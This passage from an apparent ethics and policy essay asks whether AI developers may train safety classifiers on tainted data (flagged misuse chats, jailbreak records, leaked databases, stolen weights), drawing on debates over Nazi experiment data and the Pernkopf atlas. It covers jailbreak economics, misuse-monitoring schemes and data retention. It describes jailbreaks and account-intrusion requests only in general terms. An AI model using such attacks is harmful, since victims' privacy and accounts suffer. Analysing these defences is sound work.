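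Caplan would allow the Dachau data to be used if there were no other way to save a life or prevent intense suffering, but he says neither war nor national security justifies using information from torture. These positions look inconsistent, since the police also want to save lives. One way to reconcile them, which he doesn't offer, is that using the data can no longer encourage the Dachau doctors, while agencies that torture may torture again.

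### Helping with a wrong and using its results

Catholic moral theology has detailed rules on cooperation with evil, which means helping another person commit a wrong. Formal cooperation, in which the helper intends the wrong, is never permissible. Material cooperation, in which the helper foresees the wrong without intending it, may be permissible, depending on how directly the help contributes to the wrong, how serious the wrong is and what the helper would lose by refusing.

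Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, argues that these rules don't fit cases where someone uses the results or by-products of another person's wrong for their own purposes, which she calls appropriation. A scientist who uses the Dachau data today, for example, can't help the Nazis. Appropriation raises its own moral problems, but people who treat it as cooperation tend to conclude, mistakenly, that the user must intend the wrong.

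Her example is an undertaker who opens a business near the mob's headquarters in Al Capone's Chicago. He expects murders and earns his living from them, but he doesn't intend them, because nothing he does affects whether they happen. By the same reasoning, researchers who use tissue from aborted fetuses don't intend the abortions if they have no control over them. They might intend the abortions if they signed a contract requiring a clinic to supply a certain number of fetal remains each year.

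The equivalent of formal cooperation is what Kaveny calls ratification, in which the user adopts the wrongdoer's act as if it were their own. Neo-Nazis who built on the Dachau experiments would be ratifying them, which is always wrong. For everyone else she proposes a set of questions, including these:

- Does the user want the thing the wrongdoer was after, or only a by-product?
- Are the user's purposes the same as the wrongdoer's, merely different, or opposed to them?
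- Does the user have a just claim to the thing?
- Will the use help the wrongdoer to excuse the wrong?
- How grave was the wrong, how serious is the reason for use, and is there another way?

On these questions, she finds using the Dachau data extremely difficult to justify, even for researchers who detest the Nazis. The data was exactly what the experimenters wanted, nobody could have obtained it without the crime, and the experimenters and later researchers both wanted it to learn about the human body. Fetal tissue, by contrast, is only a by-product of abortion and can also come from miscarriages. But abortion continues, so she thinks a useful supply of tissue may make people less willing to reconsider the practice.

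In December 2020, the Vatican kept to the language of cooperation when it considered Covid-19 vaccines developed or tested with cell lines grown from fetuses aborted decades earlier. Farahani and Janhonen report that it treated accepting such a vaccine as passive material cooperation, remote enough from the abortion to be acceptable. This held only if no ethically irreproachable vaccine was available and acceptance didn't imply approval of abortion. The Vatican also urged companies and governments to produce alternatives. Kaveny's term seems more accurate here, since accepting a vaccine can't contribute to an abortion that took place decades before.

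*The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* separates two possible wrongs in the history of these cell lines. People reasonably disagree about whether the abortions were wrong, but more would agree that it was wrong to take the tissue without the women's consent. The article argues that even if both were wrong, using the results is ethically required when the benefits are great enough. On this view, people who refuse have to justify the resulting harm to those whom the vaccine would have protected.

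Farahani and Janhonen also distinguish a patient who receives a treatment from a researcher who knowingly chooses an illicit dataset to develop the treatment. Only the researcher decides to build on the wrong. A developer who picks the training data for a safety classifier is like the researcher, and a customer who later installs the classifier is like the patient.

### What use expresses about the victims

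Fink argues in *Reject Nazi Data* that a society which willingly uses data from Nazi experiments tacitly endorses how the experimenters got it. Czech (2021) argues in *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization* that using specimens from the victims, or data derived from them, may harm the victims' posthumous rights and also morally harms society. Farahani and Janhonen draw on Thomas Aquinas to describe two forms of complicity in such wrongs: flattering the wrongdoer and failing to denounce the wrong.

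Cohen finds more than a touch of hypocrisy in using the data while condemning the experiments, because he thinks use lends them legitimacy even with a disclaimer. He still allows use when the data is valid, no other source exists and it could save lives. But he considers a single disclaimer insufficient and wants users to describe in full what the experimenters did.

In 1989, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Lee Thomas, barred the use of data from a Nazi experiment on phosgene, a toxic gas used to make plastics and pesticides. A Nazi doctor had exposed 52 French prisoners to the gas during the war, and four died. A draft study for the agency drew on the experiment, and 22 of the agency's scientists signed a letter of protest. Cohen thinks Thomas was wrong, because people living near the factories were at risk and human data was scarce. But the agency could also draw on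 animal experiments and the medical records of workers accidentally injured by the gas. It is unclear how much the refusal harmed people living near the factories, because nobody showed that the Nazi data would have led to a different safety limit.

The American Medical Association holds that physicians should "virtually never" publish data from unethical experiments (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021, *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Related to the Legacies of the Holocaust*). It makes a rare exception if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other such data exists, and people would certainly die without it. Physicians who rely on the exception should disclose the data's origin, describe what was unethical about the experiments, give compelling reasons for using the data, and show respect for the victims.

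A rule that strict would probably exclude the best-known recent use of Nazi-era material, that of Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas. Pernkopf was a high-ranking Nazi who headed Vienna's institute of anatomy, and many people regard his atlas as a high point of anatomical illustration. During the war his institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 people the regime had executed, many for their politics or for acts of resistance, and his artists very probably drew some of them. The publisher eventually stopped printing the atlas, but copies remain in libraries. *Body of evidence* describes a 1997 letter in which the University of Vienna told libraries about this history and left them to decide whether and how to use the work.

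Schweikart and Chaet describe a surgeon who needed the atlas's nerve maps to operate on a patient with unbearable pain. Afterwards the patient was free of pain for the first time in years. The surgery was meant to relieve suffering, not to prevent a certain death, so the case fits Caplan's test better than the association's.

The surgeon, Susan Mackinnon, asked whether such use was right, and Rabbi Joseph Polak answered in the Vienna Protocol of November 2017, which Seidelman, Elbaum and Hildebrandt published in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains* (2017). According to Boston University, the protocol is mainly about what to do when someone finds remains that are or may be Jewish, but it also covers the atlas. It lets surgeons use the pictures to help patients if they make known exactly what the pictures are. Polak reasoned that this gives the dead at least some of the dignity they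 are owed. *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Zubovic, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which Polak co-wrote, presents a surgical case.

Disclosure is harder for someone who trains a classifier. Caplan worries that tainted information becomes part of medical knowledge unnoticed, until nobody remembers its source. Training has much the same effect, because it merges a stolen record with thousands of others and the finished weights don't show where the data came from. The developer could still state publicly what kinds of data it used and where they came from, without releasing attacks that others might copy.

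### The user's own integrity

Kaveny thinks the main danger of appropriation is to the character of the person who does it. People who keep making use of a wrong may come to see it more favourably, which she calls seepage. They may also deceive themselves about their motives, like the undertaker who is sure he would turn Capone in if he could.

She also imagines a wounded soldier who reaches safety by following a comrade who breaks the rules of war to clear a path. If the comrade has a change of heart halfway and asks whether he should stop, the soldier will find it very hard to say yes.

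Pozos felt a milder form of this pressure during the Gulf War, when he tested protective suits on US sailors and marines who had all consented and could stop when they wished. He recalls how easily he got caught up in the urgency of the work, and wanting to do as much as possible for the troops. According to Farahani and Janhonen, he at first argued for using the Dachau data, began to have doubts by 1987, and by 1992 thought that scientists should have access to it but should not cite it. In his later chapter, Pozos still defends much of the data as accurate, but he says that using it as a benchmark would treat the people who died as physiological specimens.

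The integrity argument is hard to test because few people record how their own standards slip. Refusing to use data can also show a fault of character. Cohen imagines a doctor who murders a man for his heart while another patient is dying and needs a transplant. Throwing the heart away would not help the murdered man, and Cohen thinks surgeons must transplant it. He accepts that data seldom offers such a certain benefit, so the example supports using data only when a particular person will probably die or suffer badly without it.

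### Why the cases came out differently

| | Dachau data | Pernkopf atlas | Torture intelligence | Vaccine cell lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the wrong | Torture of hundreds, about 80 deaths | Artists probably drew executed prisoners; the institute received at least 1,377 bodies | Varies, and may be continuing | A few abortions, whose wrongness people dispute, and missing consent |
| Living victims | Some in 1989; few if any now | Relatives of the dead | Often the person tortured | Possibly the women |
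| Substitutes | Animal studies, accident records, mild cooling of volunteers | Other atlases, less detailed on some nerves | Ordinary police work, if there is time | Other vaccines, in some places |
| Does use work against the same kind of wrong? | No | No | Rarely: it may stop a bombing, but not torture | No |
| Outcome | Wide use after the war, then growing refusal | Use to help patients, with disclosure | Courts may not admit it; police may act on it | Use if no better vaccine is available |

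Whether people accept the use of such data seems to depend more on the available substitutes than on the scale of the wrong. Surgeons may use the atlas despite the number of people executed, while many doctors reject the Dachau data, which came from far fewer deaths. Most of the permissions depend on having no good alternative, and Hayward's case looked weaker once people knew how much had come from animals. This makes it harder for a developer to justify using a leaked database, because paid testers and synthetic data can already provide most of what is needed.

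Training a defence on an attack differs from these uses because it can make the original wrong harder to repeat. A better anatomical drawing doesn't prevent executions, and a vaccine doesn't prevent abortions.

### When use makes an attack less useful

A jailbreak is valuable to its author only while it works. Peng and colleagues found that retraining on a single example can block most attacks of the same kind, so a developer who trains on a jailbreak takes away most of what its author wanted. Using the data therefore tends to discourage the wrong, which reverses the incentive argument. Attackers may respond by inventing new attacks, but they would do that after any successful defence.

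The answers to Kaveny's questions also favour this use. The attacker wanted an answer from the model, and the record of the attempt is a by-product. The developer wants such attempts to fail, so it is like the prosecutor in her example, whose career depends on crimes but whose purposes are directly opposed to the criminals'. Her question about excuses still raises one difficulty, because someone who jailbreaks chatbots for fun can tell himself that he is making them safer, and he will be partly right if developers train on what he types.

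Payment changes the calculation. Suppose that a jailbreak is worth V to its author if the developer never learns of it, that retraining removes a fraction r of this value, and that the developer pays P for the example. The author does better than if the developer had never found out only when

P > r × V

If the jailbreak is worth $2,000 to its author and retraining removes 90% of that value, any payment above $1,800 makes writing jailbreaks more attractive. This assumes that the author hands over the jailbreak before using it. Someone who uses it for six months and then sells it has already gained most of the $2,000, so nearly all the payment is a bonus. A developer can reduce this problem by paying only for attacks that the author reports promptly and hasn't used on anyone.

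For a stolen database, r is close to zero. Training a classifier on the logs doesn't stop the intruder from selling the names and e-mail addresses in them, so any payment makes the theft more profitable. The same is true of a stolen model, which works just as well for criminals after a developer has bought a copy. The classifier may stop other people from breaking into accounts, which is a better purpose than profiting from the leak. But it gives this intruder no reason to regret the break-in, so the reversal that helps with jailbreaks doesn't help here.

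Bounty programmes also pay people to produce attacks, but Sharma and colleagues' bounty encouraged no wrong, because the system's owner had invited the attacks. Ordering data is a problem when people can produce it only by wronging somebody. If a developer orders 5,000 genuine phishing conversations from a contractor by the end of the quarter and doesn't ask how the contractor will get them, the contractor may defraud people to fill the order. This resembles Kaveny's contract for fetal remains. The developer is then complicit in the ordinary sense, because its order helps to cause the fraud and doesn't just predict it.

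A developer can also end up encouraging attacks without paying anyone. A safety team that depends on fresh examples may leave a known weakness open for a few weeks to collect more of them, and call the delay research. This is the self-deception Kaveny describes, and it can harm other people. If the man who wants to read his former wife's e-mail gets his instructions during those weeks, she has a complaint against the developer for not fixing the weakness at once.

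### Who can speak for the victims

Victims might not agree to a use of the data even if it frustrates wrongdoers. The developer's good purpose is a reason to ask the former wife whether she would want the record used or destroyed, but it doesn't show which she would choose.

People have often claimed to know what the victims of Nazi experiments would have wanted, but they have disagreed. Cohen reports that Efraim Zuroff of the Simon Wiesenthal Center thought researchers could remind people of the crimes by dedicating their work to the dead. The physician Howard Spiro replied that learning from the experiments honours nobody and makes the Nazis our partners in the torture. Immanuel Jakobovits, the British chief rabbi, said that using the data gives the deaths no meaning and further dishonours the dead. Pozos writes that victims' relatives feared continued use would show support for Nazi ideas,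 while a few Dachau survivors thought it permissible.

Farahani and Janhonen describe a proposal by the philosopher Quinn that victims, or relatives and others acting for them, should control the data. On Quinn's view, dignity depends on control over one's own life, which the experimenters took away, and control over the data gives some of it back. Farahani and Janhonen themselves suggest that a body under UNESCO, with victims' representatives on its board, should hold all such data and approve each use. They would also require a minimum expected benefit, measured in years of healthy life, so that nobody could use the data to develop cosmetics.

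Most people in a leaked chatbot database are still alive, and the company that lost the logs has its users' addresses. The developer therefore has less excuse for guessing what those people would want than the hypothermia researchers had. It could ask the company to contact its users, though this would not reach the people whom users wrote about. A panel of people affected by similar breaches could advise on which uses would distress them, but it couldn't consent on anyone else's behalf.

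If the former wife objects, the developer can remove the conversation and write an invented one that uses the same tactic. The researchers who wanted the Dachau curve could not replace it with invented data, so the developer would need a much better reason to overrule her than they needed to use the curve.

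## Using conversations flagged as misuse

A developer already has the conversations it flags as misuse, but it needs permission to use them, and it may want them for two purposes. One is to store them for a time and look for misuse that shows only across many requests. The other is to train a classifier, which changes the classifier's weights in a way that remains after the developer deletes the text. Users could reasonably accept the storage and refuse the training, so the developer needs a separate justification for each.

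### What the companies' terms allow

Anthropic can train on a consumer's conversations if they are flagged for safety, even when the user has switched training off. It says the purpose is to detect breaches and enforce its rules, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", the staff who deal with misuse. ConductAtlas recorded a broader clause in the company's consumer terms, which also allows training on flagged material to "advance our safety research". That could include research on Claude itself, which a user who had switched training off would probably not expect.

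An earlier Anthropic privacy policy ruled out training on users' chats by default, but made an exception for flagged chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how the company then reversed the default. From September 25, 2025, it could train on chats unless the user switched this off, and it could still train on flagged chats even if the user had done so.

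Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets these periods for consumer accounts:

| Record | Longest normal storage |
|---|---|
| A chat the user has deleted | 30 days |
| Chats the user allows for training, with identifying details removed | 5 years |
| The text of a flagged chat | 2 years |
| The safety system's scores for a flagged chat | 7 years |

The scores can therefore outlast the text by five years. If the system flagged someone by mistake, the company could still hold a score marking them as suspicious after deleting the only evidence that would clear them.

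OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) is less definite, with no explicit clause on training with flagged chats after a user opts out. Under the policy, OpenAI trains on a user's content if training is switched on or the user gives feedback. Preventing misuse is a separate purpose, for which OpenAI may monitor anything users submit, and it may keep content from banned accounts without a fixed time limit. OpenAI could argue that training a detector is part of preventing misuse, but a user who had opted out could just as reasonably read the policy as not allowing their chats to be used this way.

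Google and Meta have relied on broad permissions for ordinary product training. In 2025, Google warned users in its Gemini chatbot's privacy notice that human reviewers read some chats. It kept those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history. Meta began training on Europeans' exchanges with its chatbot in May 2025 and gave them a form for objecting. When a company already trains on so many conversations, a special rule for flagged ones probably matters less.

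Business customers get better terms. OpenAI trains on their data only if they opt in, and it normally keeps the logs it uses to check for abuse for no more than 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Business customers' dispute with the AI companies in 2026 was about data storage.

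### The 2026 dispute over retention

The dispute began with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 9, 2026, which first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the retained data was not for training, even where the rule overrode a zero-retention agreement. Consumers saw no change because the company already stored their chats. Anthropic allowed only a small group of approved staff to review conversations, and only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A log that the staff could not alter recorded each access.

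Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud service had to change their settings to allow data retention. Three days later, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models, citing a US export-control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had turned on data sharing for a whole account to restore the old setting, because they would otherwise keep forgoing zero data retention for models they could no longer use.

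Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new data retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's willingness to lose customers is some evidence that its safety reason was sincere, but it doesn't show that the company had to hold the data itself.

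On August 19, OpenAI previewed a different arrangement, called Private Safety Processing. The company agreed that safety systems need to look across conversations, but *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that would do this without staff seeing the content.

According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective, a safety classifier or a sampling rule first selects an exchange. The system then encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the record's location and receives only the category and severity of any alert. The customer can see the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

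Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers. It lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords, and flag them to the customer's staff to investigate. A bank can then review a suspicious exchange without showing its clients' records to Anthropic's employees. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable models with zero data retention. On Amazon's services, that concession ends on December 31, 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, which reproduces an Amazon announcement.

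OpenAI began its rollout on September 22 and has published a technical white paper. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the scheme as a public beta. Anthropic's 30-day rule remains the default. Its *Covered Models* list extends the rule to the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added on November 9.

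Both schemes reduce the number of people who can read a conversation, but neither stops software from reading it. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that wherever the text is stored, a program written by the AI company still has to unlock it to scan it. The article also objects that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly objects that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud doesn't restore zero retention.

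Even so, the schemes show that a company can look for patterns of misuse without collecting chats to train on. The argument for storage is strong because nobody can compare requests that have been deleted. But it does not support training on users' chats, since a developer can use paid testers, synthetic examples and a few volunteered chats instead.

The outcome is also unfair to people on consumer plans. AI companies still train on their flagged chats, while banks and law firms had enough bargaining power to keep their text away from those companies. The resulting classifiers may protect everyone, but the people least able to refuse carry the privacy risk, so Boustead and Herr's worry about leaked data applies here too.

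### How many flagged conversations are attacks

Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will flag 95 attacks and about 1,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 9% of the flagged conversations will be attacks.

The general formula is

share of flags that are attacks = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

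where p is the proportion of conversations that are attacks, s is the proportion of attacks the detector catches, and f is the proportion of innocent conversations it wrongly flags. The share is low here because attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate among innocent users produces more flags than all the attackers together. To make half the flagged conversations attacks, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of the original rate.

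The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1,000 in every million conversations were attacks, the same detector would flag 950 of them and about 1,000 innocent chats, so nearly half the flags would be correct. A company can reach a rate that high by counting every playful jailbreak as an attack. The log then contains more true attacks, but most of them wronged hardly anyone.

Better classifiers have not removed the problem of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If only 100 of those million queries were attacks, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms.

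The developer can check the flagged chats before training. Suppose a second model keeps 90% of the true attacks and removes 95% of the false alarms. About 86 attacks and 50 innocent chats would remain, so roughly 63% of the training set would be attacks. Human reviewers might do better, but they would have to read about 1,000 innocent people's conversations.

The developer may not want to leave out wrongly flagged chats anyway. A classifier learns to stop making a mistake from examples of that mistake, so these chats are among the most useful harmless examples a developer can get. But the people who wrote them also have the best reason to object to their use. If the developer in this example stores flagged chats for two years, it could be holding about 24,000 innocent conversations marked as suspicious at any time.

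### Whether users have agreed, or lost the right to object

Agreement to the terms of service is a poor justification for training on flagged chats from someone who opted out of training, because the developer is using a general document to override a specific choice. Users also can't avoid this by behaving well, since they can't predict which messages a detector will flag. The people they write about haven't consented at all.

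Most users also don't picture what may happen to their words. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a person's AI account may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". If that is right, accepting unread terms is even weaker permission here than elsewhere.

Survey evidence suggests that the public cares about consent. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be free to train on public, possibly copyrighted material without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. They recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population.

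The survey questions also didn't cover private chats or safety. People might object more strongly to training on a private conversation than on a published article, or they might accept it if it helped to stop crimes. The survey is better evidence of a gap between practitioners and the public. Practitioners were about eight times as likely to favour training without consent, so a developer's staff shouldn't rely on their own sense of what users would accept.

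A developer could get much better consent by asking users after their conversations are flagged. When a reviewer finds that a flag was wrong, the developer could tell the user and ask to use the conversation to prevent similar mistakes. Many wrongly blocked users might agree. This wouldn't work for attackers, who would mostly refuse and would learn that the developer had noticed them.

A developer might justify using attackers' conversations by appealing to forfeiture, the idea that people who violate others' rights lose some of their own. A burglar can't complain that a camera in the house filmed him. Similarly, a man who asks for help getting into his former wife's e-mail has little ground for complaint if the developer uses his request to block similar ones.

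But he loses only the rights connected with what he did. If he had described his depression earlier in the same conversation, his attempt to break into an account would not entitle the developer to use that passage. The former wife has lost no rights, and the text may contain her details. Forfeiture also can't justify using the other 1,000 flagged chats in the example, because the people who wrote them attacked nobody. Before relying on forfeiture, the developer would have to establish who the attackers were, and at present it usually decides this alone, without hearing from the user.

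Self-defence is a better justification for blocking a user than for training on their conversation. A person under attack may do what is necessary and proportionate to stop the attack, and a company may likewise refuse a harmful request, examine the account and close it. Training a classifier on the request mostly stops other people later. The company is then using the user's conversation to protect strangers from someone else, which may be permissible, but the right to defend oneself against that user doesn't explain why. The argument is a little stronger if the user keeps returning with the same jailbreak, since the retrained classifier would then stop them too.

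The most promising justification for using these conversations is public interest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guilt. Doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees, and most people accept this. But legislatures choose those diseases and limit what officials may do with the reports. An AI company that invokes the public interest sets its own limits and benefits from making them loose.

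The company also has to show a benefit large enough to justify the intrusion. New attacks seem to add far more to training than familiar ones. This supports selecting a few new attacks, removing everything personal, writing synthetic variations and deleting the originals, but not training on every flagged chat for as long as the company is allowed to store it.

### European law on the use of flagged chats

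The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one, but OpenAI's European policy relies on another, legitimate interests, for training. It relies on the same basis for preventing misuse, unless a specific law requires the processing. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must not override the interests or rights of the people concerned.

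Safety training easily meets the first condition. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave improving threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest in developing AI. Necessity is harder to show, because the company must ask whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. Evidence that synthetic data and attacks by paid testers already produce strong classifiers counts against bulk training on flagged chats. In the final balancing, regulators consider what users could reasonably expect, and users who have switched training off have an especially strong case that they didn't expect it.

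Users also have a legal right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. If a user objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. A clause in the terms can't settle in advance whether it has such grounds. Anthropic might be able to show them for a chat that revealed a new way to get help with a biological weapon, but would struggle to do so for a student's wrongly flagged homework.

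A company that collected a message in order to answer it must also check whether training a detector on it is compatible with that original purpose. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use may affect the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption or the removal of names. Training a detector to protect the same service is fairly closely linked to the original purpose, much more so than training a new commercial model.

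Flagged chats are also more likely than ordinary ones to contain data that the law specially protects, such as information about health, sex life or political opinions. For example, a chat that a self-harm detector has flagged will often be about health. The company could not use this data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It would also need one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent.

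Only an official authority may control the processing of data about criminal offences, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises someone else. It isn't obvious that a safety flag counts as such data, since it records a suspicion and most suspicions are wrong. The UK's Data Protection Act expressly includes alleged offences, but the EU regulation has no such wording. A developer can reduce the problem by removing the link between each conversation and the user's account before training, because an anonymous prompt looks much less like a criminal record than a list of named users marked "attempted hacking" does.

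In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and running AI systems, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow leftover sensitive data in training sets if the company had tried to avoid and remove it. The draft will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopt it, and they can change it first.

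The package's right to object could hurt safety teams, even though the package is known for helping AI companies. Under the Commission's draft, a company could no longer reject an objection by citing compelling grounds, even for a flagged chat. An attacker could then keep his attempts out of the training set just by objecting. Lawmakers could make an exception for security, but it would need to be narrow enough that companies couldn't use it for ordinary product training.

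### Reuse for other purposes

Companies have used security data commercially before. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government charges over its use of phone numbers and e-mail addresses to target advertising. Users had supplied these details willingly, but to protect their accounts.

The boundary is harder to draw with chatbots because safety is part of the product. A model that refuses attacks without refusing honest questions is safer and also sells better. Anthropic's wording about models for its Safeguards team gives a fairly clear limit, since an auditor could check which models were trained on the flagged chats. The phrase "safety research" is much less clear. A company using the broader phrase could store flagged chats separately, name the models it trains on them, and require outside approval for any new use.

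Stored text can also leave the developer's control. OpenAI's European policy allows the company to transfer personal data to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, a court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. A company may therefore be unable to keep a promise to delete flagged chats after two years. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected by the order because it had never stored their data.

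### The people who read the logs

Someone usually has to check what a classifier has flagged, but users seldom realise that a person may read their chats. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

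These contractors were improving the quality of answers, not investigating misuse. Safety reviewers probably see worse material, because detectors select for violence, abuse and despair. Removing names protects users less in such chats, because a description of an assault or an illness may be enough to identify someone. Anthropic's tamper-proof log of who opened which chat is a useful safeguard against snooping, but it doesn't help users who object to anyone reading their chats at all.

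Reading the material can also harm the reviewer. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a detector for toxic text. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers the magazine interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Much of the text seemed to come from the internet rather than users' chats, but flagged conversations would expose reviewers to similar content.

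The developer therefore can't protect innocent users just by adding more human checks. Each extra check keeps some of their conversations out of the training set, but it also means that another stranger reads their words and that reviewers do more distressing work. Automated checks partly avoid these problems. The developer could send people only the cases that two models classify differently, show them the relevant passage without the rest of the conversation, and limit how many hours a day anyone spends on the worst material.

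### Researchers whom the detector takes for attackers

Security researchers, biologists and people who study extremism ask the questions that detectors look for. Forrester reports Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's safeguards hand over fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model when questions touch on hacking, biology or chemistry. That could still be tens of thousands of sessions in every million. It shows how many ordinary users a cautious safeguard can affect, although a handover isn't the same as a flag for human review.

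When a researcher's conversation is flagged, the developer may store their unpublished work for two years and a reviewer may read it. If the flag was wrong, training on it can make the error worse. If the developer in the example treated every flag as a correct label, about 1,000 of its 1,095 "attacks" would be innocent conversations. The retrained classifier would learn to treat a virologist's questions as attacks and flag more virologists, which would add more wrong labels to the next round of training.

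Appeals can correct some of these errors. Under OpenAI's scheme for business customers, the company can't see the conversation behind an alert. A customer can choose to share the text to explain a mistaken flag, but may have to give up some of the privacy it paid for. A university might be unable to share the text if it included patients' records.

Developers could instead let researchers register in advance, and keep their chats out of the attack data unless a person had confirmed a label. Simply switching off monitoring for registered accounts would not be enough, because attackers could steal them. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has found involved credentials stolen from business customers. If an attacker used a registered virologist's password, the detector could not distinguish the attacker from the virologist.

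## Using stolen model weights, leaked databases and data taken by AI agents

A developer collects flagged conversations from its own users, who have at least clicked through its terms. Stolen weights and leaked databases come from companies and people who may never have dealt with the developer. It has no agreement with them to rely on, and they haven't attacked it.

### The stolen hiring model

The most detailed published analysis of such a case is *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), by the computer security researchers Kohno and Acar and the philosopher Loh. In its hypothetical case, thieves have taken a hiring company's model and its files on job applicants, and researchers must decide whether to study the stolen material. The case is a version of the trolley problem, in which an operator can let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it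 kills one. They designed it so that the two best-known approaches to ethics would lead to different answers.

Consequentialist reasoning compares the total benefits and harms of each choice. Suppose the study would show whether the model turns down qualified applicants because of their sex. The harm the theft has already done is the same whether or not anyone does the study, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A consequentialist would weigh the benefit to future applicants against the risk that the researchers let the files leak again, the distress of applicants who hear about the study, and any encouragement it gives to thieves. If the researchers store the files securely and have good reason to suspect discrimination, a consequentialist will probably support the study.

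Duty-based reasoning starts from people's rights, such as privacy and control over their own lives. The applicants sent their files to a company because they wanted a job. They kept the right to decide who else reads those files, and neither the theft nor the value of a study cancels it. In Immanuel Kant's version, nobody may treat other people merely as a means. Researchers who read the files without asking would be using the applicants for a purpose they had no chance to refuse. Kant also recognised a duty to help others, but he left people some choice about how to fulfil it. Respecting the applicants' rights allows no such choice, so the researchers would have to find another way to help job-seekers.

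Doubling the number of future applicants the study would help makes the consequentialist case for it much stronger without changing the duty-based objection. There is less conflict between the two approaches if the researchers test the model without opening any real files. They could send it invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The only remaining objection would be the company's claim to secrecy, which is weak if the secrecy conceals unlawful discrimination.

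Kohno and colleagues don't say which approach is right, but they warn researchers against picking whichever one justifies a decision they have already made. They have also sat on conference committees that couldn't agree about a paper, and they think such disputes are hard to resolve when some members are weighing outcomes, others are defending rights, and neither group has noticed the difference. A developer's reviewers could easily get stuck in the same way over a rival's leaked logs. If one reviewer argues that using the logs would prevent 20 attacks a month and another objects that the users never agreed to this, a better estimate of the number of attacks won't resolve their disagreement.

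The hiring study is easier to defend than the developer's project. The study needs that company's model to test whether the company discriminates, and some of the people in the files may be the ones it treated unfairly. The developer doesn't need any particular rival's logs to build a safety classifier, and the classifier would mostly protect people who aren't in them.

### When a developer gets its own stolen model back

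Suppose a thief steals a model and retrains it to write scam messages, and the police then return it to the company that built it. The company owns the original, and the thief has no better claim to the changes than a car thief has to new tyres he fitted. The company can't misappropriate its own trade secrets, so it would be at legal risk only if the thief had mixed in another company's model or data.

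The changes could be useful. If W is the original set of weights and W′ the returned set, the company can calculate

Δ = W′ − W

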